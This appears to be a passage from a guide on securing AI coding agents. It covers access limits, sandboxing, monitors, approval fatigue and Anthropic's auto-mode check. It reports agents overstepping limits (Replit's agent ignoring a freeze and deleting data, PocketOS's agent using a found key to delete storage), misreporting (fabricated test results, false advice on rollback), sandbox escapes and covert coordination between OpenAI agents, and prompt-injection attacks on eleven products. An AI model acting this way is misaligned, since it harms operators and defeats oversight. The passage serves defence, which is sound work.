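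When a vendor is slow to disclose its model's failure, the vendor has failed too. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". An agency that doesn't know about a breach can't examine its logs while the evidence is fresh, close the gap or warn anyone whose records the agent might have seen. The government couldn't do any of this for about three months, and the delay would have been just as long if the breach had been serious.

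A delay like this can mean that the vendor didn't notice the incident and needs better monitoring, or that it noticed and kept quiet, which makes it a company to avoid. To tell which happened, a buyer needs to know when the incident occurred, when the vendor discovered it and when it told the people affected. In the case of Anthropic's January break-in, the company discovered the incident in August and disclosed it in September, so most of the delay came before discovery. A contract can set a deadline for telling customers, but the owner of a breached system may not be a customer and so may have no such contract.

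Both kinds of distrust also apply when an operator buys an agent and the software that checks it from the same company. The two may share blind spots, but Gorbett and colleagues found that a checker from another model family may be little better in this respect. The stronger reasons for buying the checker from another company concern the vendor. One intruder, one bad update or one management decision could weaken both the agent and its checker, and the company benefits commercially when its checker finds little wrong with its agent.

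The software company could still reasonably use the vendor's checker for routine work, because the vendor may understand its model's faults better than anyone else and can examine the model's internal activity, which outsiders often can't. Alongside the checker, the company could keep its own logs where neither product can change them and have someone outside the vendor review a sample.

### Questions to ask before buying

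The first list concerns the vendor, which should answer in writing:

- Who outside our organisation can read what we send, change the model we are running or switch it off?
- What do you keep, for how long, and do you train models on it?
- Whose model is this product built on, and will you tell us before that changes?
- How soon after discovering an incident will you tell us, and will you also tell outsiders whose systems your agents have entered?
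- Which independent body has checked your account of past incidents, and what did you let it see?
- If you changed your terms or withdrew the product, how long could we keep using the version we have?

The second list concerns the model. The vendor can help with some of the answers, but the operator has to check them on its own systems:

- What can the agent reach with the accounts we plan to give it, including any keys it might find there?
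- Which of our limits would still hold if it ignored every written instruction?
- What did it do in our own trials when it got stuck or lacked a permission it needed?
- Who can stop it at three in the morning, how long does that take, and when did they last practise?
- Which harmful changes could it make using only the access it needs, and who would notice?
- Which tests will we repeat when a new version arrives, and can we stay on the old one until it passes?

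## Limits that do not depend on the model behaving well

An operator that wants its limits to hold even if an agent ignores every written instruction can take much of the design from work done in the 1970s. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out eight design principles for shared computers, because nobody knew how to build one without flaws. They offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so designers should re-examine any part of a design that breaks one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies several of the same principles to agents.

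The hypothetical software company can start by identifying what its coding agents can reach, because it can't take away access it doesn't know about.

### List what the agents can reach

The quick way to check what an agent can access is to read the list of permissions the company has granted. At PocketOS, such a list might have looked reassuring, because the agent used a key it found in an unrelated file. A slower check, in which an engineer logs in with the agent's own account and looks for every file, key and service it can reach, also finds access that nobody remembers granting.

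The list also has to include access that an agent could give itself. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way that a user, O'Hara, could read a certain file. An auditor has to check whether O'Hara can read it now, whether O'Hara can change who may read it, and then whether O'Hara can change who may make that change. An agent that can edit its own security settings fails the second check, even if its official list of permissions is short.

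The company must also decide whether the agents share the engineers' accounts. Sharing saves some work, but the records then don't show whether an agent or an engineer deleted something, and revoking the agent's access also locks out the engineer. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent its own identity and keys, keeping a register of them, and regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running. If a running agent isn't in the register, the register is out of date and the agent should have no access.

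### Remove what the task does not need

*Least privilege* means giving each person or program what Saltzer and Schroeder call "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage an accident can do and leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege.

The company can list what the agents must not do or what they may do. A list of prohibitions is more convenient at first, because the agents can do anything that nobody thought to ban. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred lists of permissions because people notice mistakes in them sooner. An agent that lacks a permission it needs gets stuck and somebody complains, whereas engineers may not notice a missing prohibition until an agent takes the dangerous action.

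Permissions can be standing or temporary. Standing permissions suit recurring work such as nightly tests. Temporary permissions expire when a task ends, which leaves a confused agent with less access to use, but somebody has to grant them each time. According to the Frontier Model Forum, granting and revoking permissions as the work proceeds is an open research problem. A reasonable compromise would be standing access to the code and the test systems, and temporary access to anything else.

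AI agents tend to keep access after they no longer need it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, which its operator reviewed only at launch. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments. The software company could find unneeded access by comparing the permissions each agent holds with those it uses. If an agent holds 40 permissions and has used 12 in three months, someone should have to justify keeping the other 28.

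The comparison works only if the company knows what each permission allows. PocketOS's agent found a key that the company had created to manage web addresses, but the key allowed any operation, including deletion.

### Isolate where the agents run

A restricted folder on an engineer's laptop is quick to set up, but the engineer's own files and keys are on the same machine. A virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, separates the agents from those files and keys better and is easy to discard after each task. A separate cloud account also keeps the agents away from the company's live systems, as long as nobody stores a key to those systems in it. The cloud account takes the most work to set up because engineers have to copy every test system the agents need.

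Each of these limits can have a gap wherever the agents share a service. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to keep shared mechanisms to a minimum, because any of them might carry information from one user to another. A company that puts each agent in its own machine but connects them all to one software package server has reconnected the agents. A shared service of this kind was a weak point in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI.

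Isolation can also fail through an unintended connection. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, got out of a test sandbox through such a connection to the internet and searched the code-sharing site GitHub for answers. An engineer can check for these connections by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox after every network change. If the attempt succeeds, the isolation has failed, even if no agent has used the connection yet.

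### Check actions outside the model

The agents' work is useful only if some of it leaves the sandbox. *Complete mediation* is the principle that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". A reference monitor does the checking. The parts that have to work for the check to be reliable are called the trusted computing base. They include the monitor, its written policy, the operating system and the isolation software, but not the model.

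The company can put the check in several places. The software that connects the model to its tools has the most information about what the agent is doing, so a check there can distinguish a test database from a live one. But an agent with a command line could reach the database by another route. A check where the network meets the internet is harder to bypass, although it may have access to little more than an address and some encrypted traffic. The database can check requests itself, which covers every route to it, but then the company depends on the rules the database's supplier offers. For the few things it must not lose, the company should probably use two of these checks.

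Railway, the cloud provider in the PocketOS case, had a good safeguard on only one route for deleting storage. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that customers who deleted storage through the dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds. Deletions requested through Railway's programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately.

Checking permissions on every request takes longer than checking once and remembering the answer, but it means a permission stops working as soon as someone withdraws it. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of relying on remembered answers because permissions change. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a support agent that keeps using a permission decision made at startup, after an attacker has taken over one of its components.

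The monitor should be small enough for people to inspect thoroughly, since its flaws may not show in normal use, when hardly anyone attempts a prohibited action. The agents must not be able to edit its policy. The policy can send some actions to a person or a second model for approval. The company can compare the monitor's records with the database's to find actions that bypassed the monitor, such as a deletion that appears only in the database's records.

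### Restrict where data may go

A permission check determines whether an agent may open a file, but it doesn't control what happens to the contents afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder called control over later use "putting strings on information". Their example was a tax adviser who needs a client's income details but shouldn't pass them to a firm that prepares mailing lists.

*Information flow control* labels data according to its source, tracks the labels as the data moves, and blocks any movement that the policy forbids. It can also keep a stranger's text from being treated as a command.

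The simplest precaution is to deny an agent at least one of three capabilities that the Frontier Model Forum describes as especially dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent that lacks any one of them is much less useful to an outsider who wants to steal data. If a company's agents read bug reports from customers, which are untrusted, it could give each agent either private data or an internet connection, but not both. Some useful jobs, such as answering customers' emails, require all three. The company can then restrict one of them, for instance by allowing email only to approved recipients.

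CaMeL, a more elaborate design that the Forum also describes, turns the user's request into a program in a restricted language. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces the policy. The interpreter follows fixed rules, so it provides a firmer guarantee than a model trained to spot attacks. But strict rules about data can block legitimate work, such as following instructions in a supplier's documentation.

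The company can check outgoing traffic for the names of the fictional customers in its test systems. If one appears, data has leaked.

### Make actions reversible

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to cover deletions made through its programming interface. This delay takes little effort to add and also protects against human mistakes. But if an agent deletes something on Friday evening, the delay ends on Sunday evening, before most people return to work. A company should base the delay on how long its staff might take to notice a deletion.

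Code is easier to protect because engineers already save every version. Backups cover more than either, provided the agents can't reach them, but the company loses whatever changed since the last one. Restoring from them can also be slow. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage at PocketOS, which is a long time for a car-rental firm to be without its bookings. The company should practise restoring its database and time it. If that takes longer than its customers would tolerate, the backups don't provide enough protection.

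Some actions cannot be undone. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user earlier than the gym's rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse that. Nor can a company take back leaked data or an email that someone has already read. For actions like these, the company has to rely on the earlier steps, or at least hold outgoing messages for a few minutes.

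### Keep records that the agents cannot alter

The agent's transcript contains the most detail about what it was trying to do, but much of it consists of the agent's own statements. Records from the monitor and the database explain less but are more reliable about what happened. The company needs both, and should copy each entry, as soon as it is written, to an account that the agents can't use. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving agents no write access to logs. Its guidance includes a hypothetical example in which an agent with broad access installs security updates and also deletes the firewall's logs, because a malicious employee included some cleanup in the request.

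Saltzer and Schroeder compared a good record to a strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can still get in, but only by damaging the cabinet, so the owner finds out. They warned that computer records rarely work so well, because an intruder can erase the signs of tampering. Numbering each entry helps, since a missing number shows that an entry was removed or never written.

Complete records can still be hard to use. Agents produce long, repetitive logs, and some of their tools may act outside what the company monitors. An attacker who misuses a trusted agent leaves entries that look legitimate. A short record of each request, the monitor's decision and the result would be easier to search than the full transcripts, which the company can store separately.

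### Practise stopping the agents

Engineers can pause the agent's software, withdraw its keys or disconnect its network. Pausing preserves the agent's working state for investigators, but it may not stop other agents that the agent started. Withdrawing the keys stops everything that uses them, including any legitimate service connected to the same account. Disconnecting the network cuts off everything in the sandbox at once, but it may leave work half done. Saltzer and Schroeder recognised this dilemma in the case of an owner who withdraws access to a file while someone is using it. Letting the person finish may be unacceptable, and cutting them off may be very disruptive.

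Stopping an agent is most useful against harm that builds up. In the TechTarget article, the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. The company's agents take about 2,700 actions a day, or 114 an hour. About that many more will go through if staff need an hour to stop them, as UK AISI did in its own incident, compared with about ten if they need five minutes.

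No one could realistically have halted the agent fast enough to save PocketOS's storage. The company needs the earlier limits or an automatic response to deal with harm that quick. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests rules that reduce an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly. In July it repeated that operators need a way to interrupt or halt agents (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). A practice shutdown has failed if anything is still running afterwards, or if the person on duty had to find out who was allowed to order it.

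### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, temporarily lost data on executives and more than 1,190 companies when Replit's coding agent ignored a freeze on changes. The agent then told him that the platform's rollback function, which restores an earlier version, would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent had also reportedly fabricated test results and data.

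Replit confirmed the deletion. LatestLY reproduces a post from 20 July in which Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said it "should never be possible".

The freeze failed because the agent still had permission to make changes. An enforced freeze would have withdrawn that permission until a person restored it. Even without a freeze, keeping the live database separate from the development database would have contained the accident, because the agent could have deleted only a test copy. Within days, Replit began introducing automatic separation of the two databases. Fortune reports that Replit also improved its rollback systems and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan changes but not make them.

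Separation would not have stopped the agent from fabricating test results, which an agent can do inside any sandbox, or corrected its bad advice about recovery. Lemkin told Fortune that they would now challenge a claim of that kind, knowing what such tools are like. The software company could avoid having to ask the agent that caused the damage by writing down its recovery steps beforehand.

### Eleven attacks on real products

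Replit's agent did its damage without an attacker, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven attacks on real products in which outsiders manipulated the AI system. The paper identifies the security principles that each attack violated, and the table gives its classification. "Human error" refers to a fifth principle, that designers must allow for people who approve a request they don't understand or set a policy wrongly.

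| Product | What an attacker could do | Principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Steal private data such as emails | Least privilege, complete mediation, information flow |
| Devin, a coding agent (first case) | Gain access to the agent's files | Least privilege, information flow |
| Devin (second case) | Obtain passwords and keys | Least privilege, information flow |
| Cursor | Obtain passwords and keys | Least privilege, information flow |
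| Claude Code | Obtain keys from a developer's machine | Least privilege, information flow |
| Agents that operate a computer | Run commands on the computer | Least privilege, information flow, human error |
| ChatGPT's Mac app | Receive a user's later conversations | Trusted computing base, information flow |
| Amp, a coding agent | Run commands on a developer's machine | Trusted computing base, information flow |
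| DeepSeek's chatbot | Take over a user's account | Complete mediation, information flow |
| Command-line tools built on language models | Interfere with the user's terminal | Complete mediation, information flow |
| ChatGPT Operator, a browsing agent | Obtain personal information | Information flow, human error |

In the paper's table, all eleven violated information flow, six violated least privilege, three violated complete mediation, and two violated the protection of the trusted computing base. The paper's text also lists a violation of least privilege for ChatGPT's Mac app, and violations of complete mediation and the trusted computing base for Cursor, which would raise those counts to seven, four and three.

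The score of eleven out of eleven is less striking than it looks, because the paper counts both secrets leaving a system and a stranger's instructions entering it as failures of information flow, and nearly any successful prompt injection involves at least one of these. The cases also aren't a random sample, since ten of them come from one researcher's blog, which is listed as an author affiliation on the paper. The company therefore can't use the counts to estimate how often each principle fails in practice.

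Anthropic required Claude Code to get a person's approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it had exempted one that could also do this. Amp's agent could change the settings that restricted it, so the restrictions depended on the agent leaving them alone. An engineer at the software company could check for both faults in a morning.

The paper argues that applying the principles would prevent a large share of such attacks, but acknowledges that some of its remedies are incomplete. For Copilot, nobody can list every safe web address. For ChatGPT Operator, requiring confirmation of every page would burden users who may lack the patience or expertise. Building a better control is still an open problem.

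### Why the principles fit agents badly

Least privilege is easiest to apply when somebody knows in advance what a program will do. The developer of a phone app builds it for a fixed set of tasks and chooses its permissions from a list. An agent receives its task in ordinary language, from a person who may not have thought about permissions. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to clear out the old test data. The engineer may know that "old" excludes data from the last release, but the database has no permission setting for that distinction.

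*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) contrasts agents with ordinary online services, where software checks that each request has the right form and credentials. An agent's authority comes from its instructions and the conversation so far. If it gives part of the job to another agent, it passes on the user's limits as text, which each agent in the chain can misread or change.

One solution would be to translate the sentence describing each task into a formal policy for allowing or refusing actions. The policy would be correct if every decision under it matched the meaning of the sentence. Nobody can fully check this, because the sentence is ambiguous. A language model could write the policy, but then the trusted computing base would include the kind of unpredictable component that the design was supposed to exclude.

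The access an agent needs also changes during the work. An agent that starts on a fault in the checkout page may find that the cause is in the payment code. If the company granted access to both at the start, it granted more than most such tasks need. If it didn't, the agent has to stop and wait for somebody to grant access to the payment code.

An agent can cause harm through a combination of actions that are each authorised. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which reviewed 116 papers, describes attacks of this kind. For example, an agent might be allowed to read a settings file and to send requests to an outside service. A monitor that considers each action separately would allow both, so the agent could send a password from the file to that service. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that security depends on an agent's behaviour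 over time, so a check has to account for what the agent has already done.

Information flow control is difficult to apply to language models. Ordinary computers can mark an area of memory as either writable data or runnable instructions, but not both, which makes it harder for incoming data to run as a program. A language model receives its user's instructions, the company's code and a stranger's web page as one stream of text. Developers have trained models to respect markers between these sources, but persistent attackers have kept getting past this training. Ignoring every outside instruction would be too strict, because an agent often has to read a manual and do what it says.

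Labels don't survive the mixing well either. Since nobody can reliably tell which inputs influenced a model's output, the safe rule is to give the output every label that any input had:

label(output) = label(input 1) ∪ label(input 2) ∪ … ∪ label(input n)

Suppose an agent reads a customer's complaint, some private code and a web page. Everything it writes from that material carries the labels of all three sources, even a message reporting only that the tests passed. A rule against sending private code outside the company would block that message too. ADEPT, an early system that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, labeled files in a similar way, giving each one the highest secrecy level among the data that went into it. The company can allow exceptions, but someone has to decide when each one is safe.

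Splitting the work between agents eases all of these problems. One agent could read the web without access to any secrets, while another changed the code without an internet connection. Each would have a narrower task, more predictable needs and fewer labels to mix. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends separating agents by function and strictly controlling what passes between them. But the agents would usually pass each other text, so a misleading web page could still affect the code through the first agent's summary. Someone would still have to inspect the code.

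## Human approval and what people who run agents do in practice

Operators can't use a sandbox to judge whether a permitted change to the code is good, so most leave some decisions to a person. Official guidance relies heavily on human approval. In practice, people who use coding agents approve almost everything the agents ask to do, and many turn off the approval requests.

### What official guidance asks for

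The strictest advice is the joint guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies published in May 2026. It advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access. Organisations should also consider whether they need an agent, since dropping a process of little value may be safer than automating it. Under the guidance, a person should approve any high-impact or hard-to-reverse action, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records.

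The agencies add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent that mistakes a serious deletion for a routine one has no reason to ask for approval. PocketOS in effect left this decision to its agent, because nothing outside the agent enforced the written rules.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop the models, says in its June 2026 brief that developers should train models to resist manipulation, the companies that deploy agents should handle sandboxes and access, and users should decide how much permission to give. The Forum also wants limits that the agent cannot override by argument, and it wants a person to confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions before the agent takes them.

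The Forum is less confident than the agencies that asking people to confirm actions works. When several agents work in parallel, nobody can realistically review every output, and people may approve requests without reading them, which would create "the illusion of oversight". The Forum treats the effect of fatigue as an open question. It suggests that people may eventually supervise whole workflows and step in only for consequential, sensitive or uncertain actions. Its members have a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but the evidence on how people use approval prompts largely supports their doubts.

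The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice in August. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that it called for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls. According to Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, the NCSC wants organisations to first choose how much autonomy an agent has. The agent can suggest actions for a person to carry out, act with a person approving each step, or act alone. The controls should get stronger as its autonomy increases. The NCSC also advises against relying on the model's built-in safety features.

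US agencies made a more pessimistic assumption in October. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises organisations to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit" weaknesses in their security. ("Super intelligence" here means AI. An executive order of September 2026 told US agencies to use the new term.) The advice differs from the May guidance partly because these voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, although they may also apply to those that deploy them.

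NIST, NSA and CISA recommend ten main practices, including narrow access, a policy that software enforces automatically, a fast way to stop agents, and drills. None of the ten is about a person approving individual actions. The agencies also want organisations to define in advance what counts as an incident or a near miss, which is an event that could easily have led to an incident but didn't, such as an agent finding a powerful key and not using it.

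There is no detailed official checklist yet for operators of agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI. In October 2026, more than a year after publishing the concept paper, NIST still listed single agents and groups of agents as proposed topics. It released a draft guide to attacks on agents and the defences against them in November, and is taking comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

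### How users respond to permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users of such a tool can face dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day, often in the middle of other work. Many stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93 per cent of prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

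A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, as at the hypothetical software company, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.999 per cent of all actions. People could therefore approve 97 per cent of actions whether they read them very carefully or not at all.

Users' settings are better evidence. In June 2026, 25 per cent of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. Anthropic also found that 62 per cent of users had switched off prompts, either altogether or for shell commands. Nearly half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

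Switching prompts off can be reasonable in a sandbox that contains nothing valuable, but the figures don't show how many of these sessions ran in one. Many probably didn't, because a sandbox takes more effort. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but says they take work to maintain, since someone has to configure each new capability, whereas switching off the prompts takes no work.

People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. *The human in the loop illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article, discusses an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by their 750th session. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often when something looked wrong, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s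 Claude Code*.

These users have largely stopped approving actions in advance and instead watch the agent and intervene. This can work well when an agent is slowly going wrong, because a person who follows the overall direction of its work may notice more than one who reads each command. It does not help when harm happens as quickly as the PocketOS deletion did.

Surveys by companies that sell security or monitoring tools are much weaker evidence about practice. Galileo's *AI Incident Response*, for example, cites the company's own survey, in which 84.9 per cent of AI teams had experienced an incident in the previous six months. Galileo sells tools for testing and monitoring AI systems, so it benefits from a high figure. The same page treats a gradual decline in performance as a typical AI failure, and a team that counts such declines as incidents will report many more than one that counts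 only deleted databases.

### A test with 1,053 people

An approval rate isn't enough to work out how many dangerous commands people let through, because nobody knows how many there were. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which it knew the number. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless, because only the text had changed.

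The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked six that the check allowed. The other combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
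| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the software check would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, rather than six, so the two tended to miss the same commands. An operator that asks a tired person to approve whatever the check has passed will therefore gain very little.

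The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early in the session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate did not change with session length. Some of the decline may have occurred because people who click quickly were more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt, but fatigue is a likely cause of much of it.

Anthropic sells the automated check, and the test setting was artificial. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than an engineer working on a live database, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for software to recognise than commands that are dangerous only in a particular company's systems. The gap is wide enough that the check would very probably still catch more commands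 like these than engineers would. But 13.6 per cent is not an estimate of what engineers catch at work, and the check may do much worse than 89 per cent on less obvious dangers.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions also favours the automated check, but is weaker evidence. A model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged, using only sessions from users who had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But users had chosen which mode to work in. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions would contain more harm even if both methods were equally good.

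### Automated review becomes the default

Anthropic introduced the check, called auto mode, as a compromise between answering every prompt and answering none. Claude Code can read files and edit those in the project without a check, because engineers can inspect and undo the edits. A separate model reviews most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not its explanations, so those explanations can't lead to a bad decision.

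When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. Because a reckless agent can respond to a refusal by trying to get around it, Anthropic instructs the agent not to do so. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops approving actions automatically and a person has to decide. If the agent is running with nobody to ask, the software shuts it down instead.

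Anthropic published the check's error rates in March 2026. It wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and 5.7 per cent of 1,000 invented attempts to send data out.

Anthropic calls the 17 per cent "the honest number", and it is the most relevant of the three for an operator. But it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any harmful action that nobody noticed.

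If these rates applied to the hypothetical company, the check would let through about two of its ten harmful actions a year, while people as inattentive as the testers would let through eight or nine. The check would also block about 4,000 harmless actions, and the agents would lose some time on each. But the miss rate depends heavily on the work. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Permission Gate* that the check missed 81 per cent of dangerous actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks. They attributed this to a very different workload rather than to an error in Anthropic's figure.

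In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. Someone who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change, for instance, has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic had tried rewriting the check's instructions to fix this but had not found a version that did more good than harm.

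The check does catch serious mistakes. Anthropic describes how someone inside the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. In another case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked both actions. Neither involved an attacker, and a busy engineer could easily have approved either one.

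Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research to improve the check against synthetic attacks. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent, and the check also improved on attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic. The attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects its agents to do unprompted, so it advises against treating 7 per cent as the miss rate in ordinary use.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It kept the mode opt-in for large organisations to give their administrators time to review the change. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the individual and team plans. OpenAI has made a similar change. Its coding agent, Codex, can pass approvals to a separate reviewer agent, according to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*.

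It is debatable whether this satisfies official guidance. The six agencies recommend having a second agent check tasks against the operator's policy, which is roughly what auto mode does. But they also want a person to approve every high-impact action, and in auto mode a model usually decides which actions are dangerous enough to stop. An operator can reduce the conflict by listing actions that the check must never approve, such as deleting anything from a live database. To carry out a listed action, a person then has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

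Auto mode also fits awkwardly with the NCSC's advice not to rely on a model's own safety features, because the check, though separate from the agent, is another model from the same vendor. Anthropic does not present the check as enough on its own. It still recommended isolated environments when it launched auto mode, and it continues to advise people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

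### Which decisions to leave to people

Some security professionals have given up on human approval. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap*, in a magazine for the profession, calls reliance on a "human-in-the-loop" a dangerous fallacy when agents work much faster than their reviewers. This is a good argument against asking a person to read every action. An engineer who approved all the hypothetical company's actions, at 114 an hour, would reach the fiftieth prompt in under half an hour. The argument is weak when the engineer is asked about only ten decisions a day.

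People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code can present a plan for the whole task before starting work, and users reject 39 per cent of these plans, compared with 3 per cent of single permission prompts. A plan is easier to judge because it describes the goal, whereas a single command may make sense only to someone who remembers the commands before it.

People who reject 39 per cent of plans are probably reading them. But they reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the proposed design, so this rate does not measure how many dangerous plans they catch. An agent can also depart from an approved plan, so approval cannot replace limits on what the agent can access.

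Asking for approval less often will not be enough by itself, because Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The request also has to show the reviewer what the command could damage. If it only says "Run this command?", the reviewer is likely to approve it quickly. For a command that deletes customer records, a better request would name the database, state how many customers' records it would delete and say whether a backup exists. Where possible, ordinary software should supply these facts instead of the agent, because an agent that has mistaken the live database for a test copy will describe it wrongly.

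People are most useful where the automated check is weakest. The check often can't tell whether the user meant to permit an action, but the user can usually answer that in a few seconds. If an engineer asks an agent to clear out old test data and the agent finds 40 files that might qualify, the software could show the engineer the list before the agent deletes anything. The engineer can then say what they meant without having to analyse a command.

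The software company could let the agents read files, edit code and run tests inside the sandbox without asking anyone. An automated check would review commands that affect anything outside it. A person would approve only a short list of actions:

- releasing a change to customers
- deleting or altering live data
- giving an agent new access
- sending data to a recipient for the first time
- removing logs or backups

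The company should write this list itself and have software outside the agent enforce it. If nobody is available to approve an action, the agent should wait. Waiting will sometimes delay a release until Monday, but otherwise the agent would make the most serious decisions when nobody is watching.

Many teams already do most of their review after the agent has finished. At Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, two of Anthropic's example customers, agents work in auto mode and engineers review the finished changes. A finished change is easier to assess than hundreds of separate commands. However, Osmani describes engineers increasingly relying on evidence that the agent produces, such as passing tests and screenshots. Reward hacking weakens that evidence, so the reviewer should also run some tests that the agent could not see or change.

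The company can also measure whether its reviewers are paying attention. Following Anthropic's method, it could occasionally change the text of a request to show a dangerous action, make sure that approving it does nothing, and count how many reviewers refuse. Staff should know that such tests happen, but not when. If reviewers approve most of the fake requests, the company should not count their approval of real ones as a safeguard.

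## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its new models could hack. It had tested the sandbox it ran them in, but it also relied on assumptions about its agents and staff that nobody seems to have tested. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that had left the sandbox broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found out about a week later.

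The fullest accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's investigation, and a longer technical report gives the details. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' messages and written reasoning, and they report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI did not pay them, but it chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their text.

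### From the first signs to disclosure

On 8 May, an agent in an OpenAI training run received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible, because it depended on online files and the agent had no internet access. The agent kept trying, and left a file in a shared service that supplied agents with software. Four days later, another agent that was also missing a file left a note there asking other agents for it. More agents found the notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet without permission. Around that time, an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

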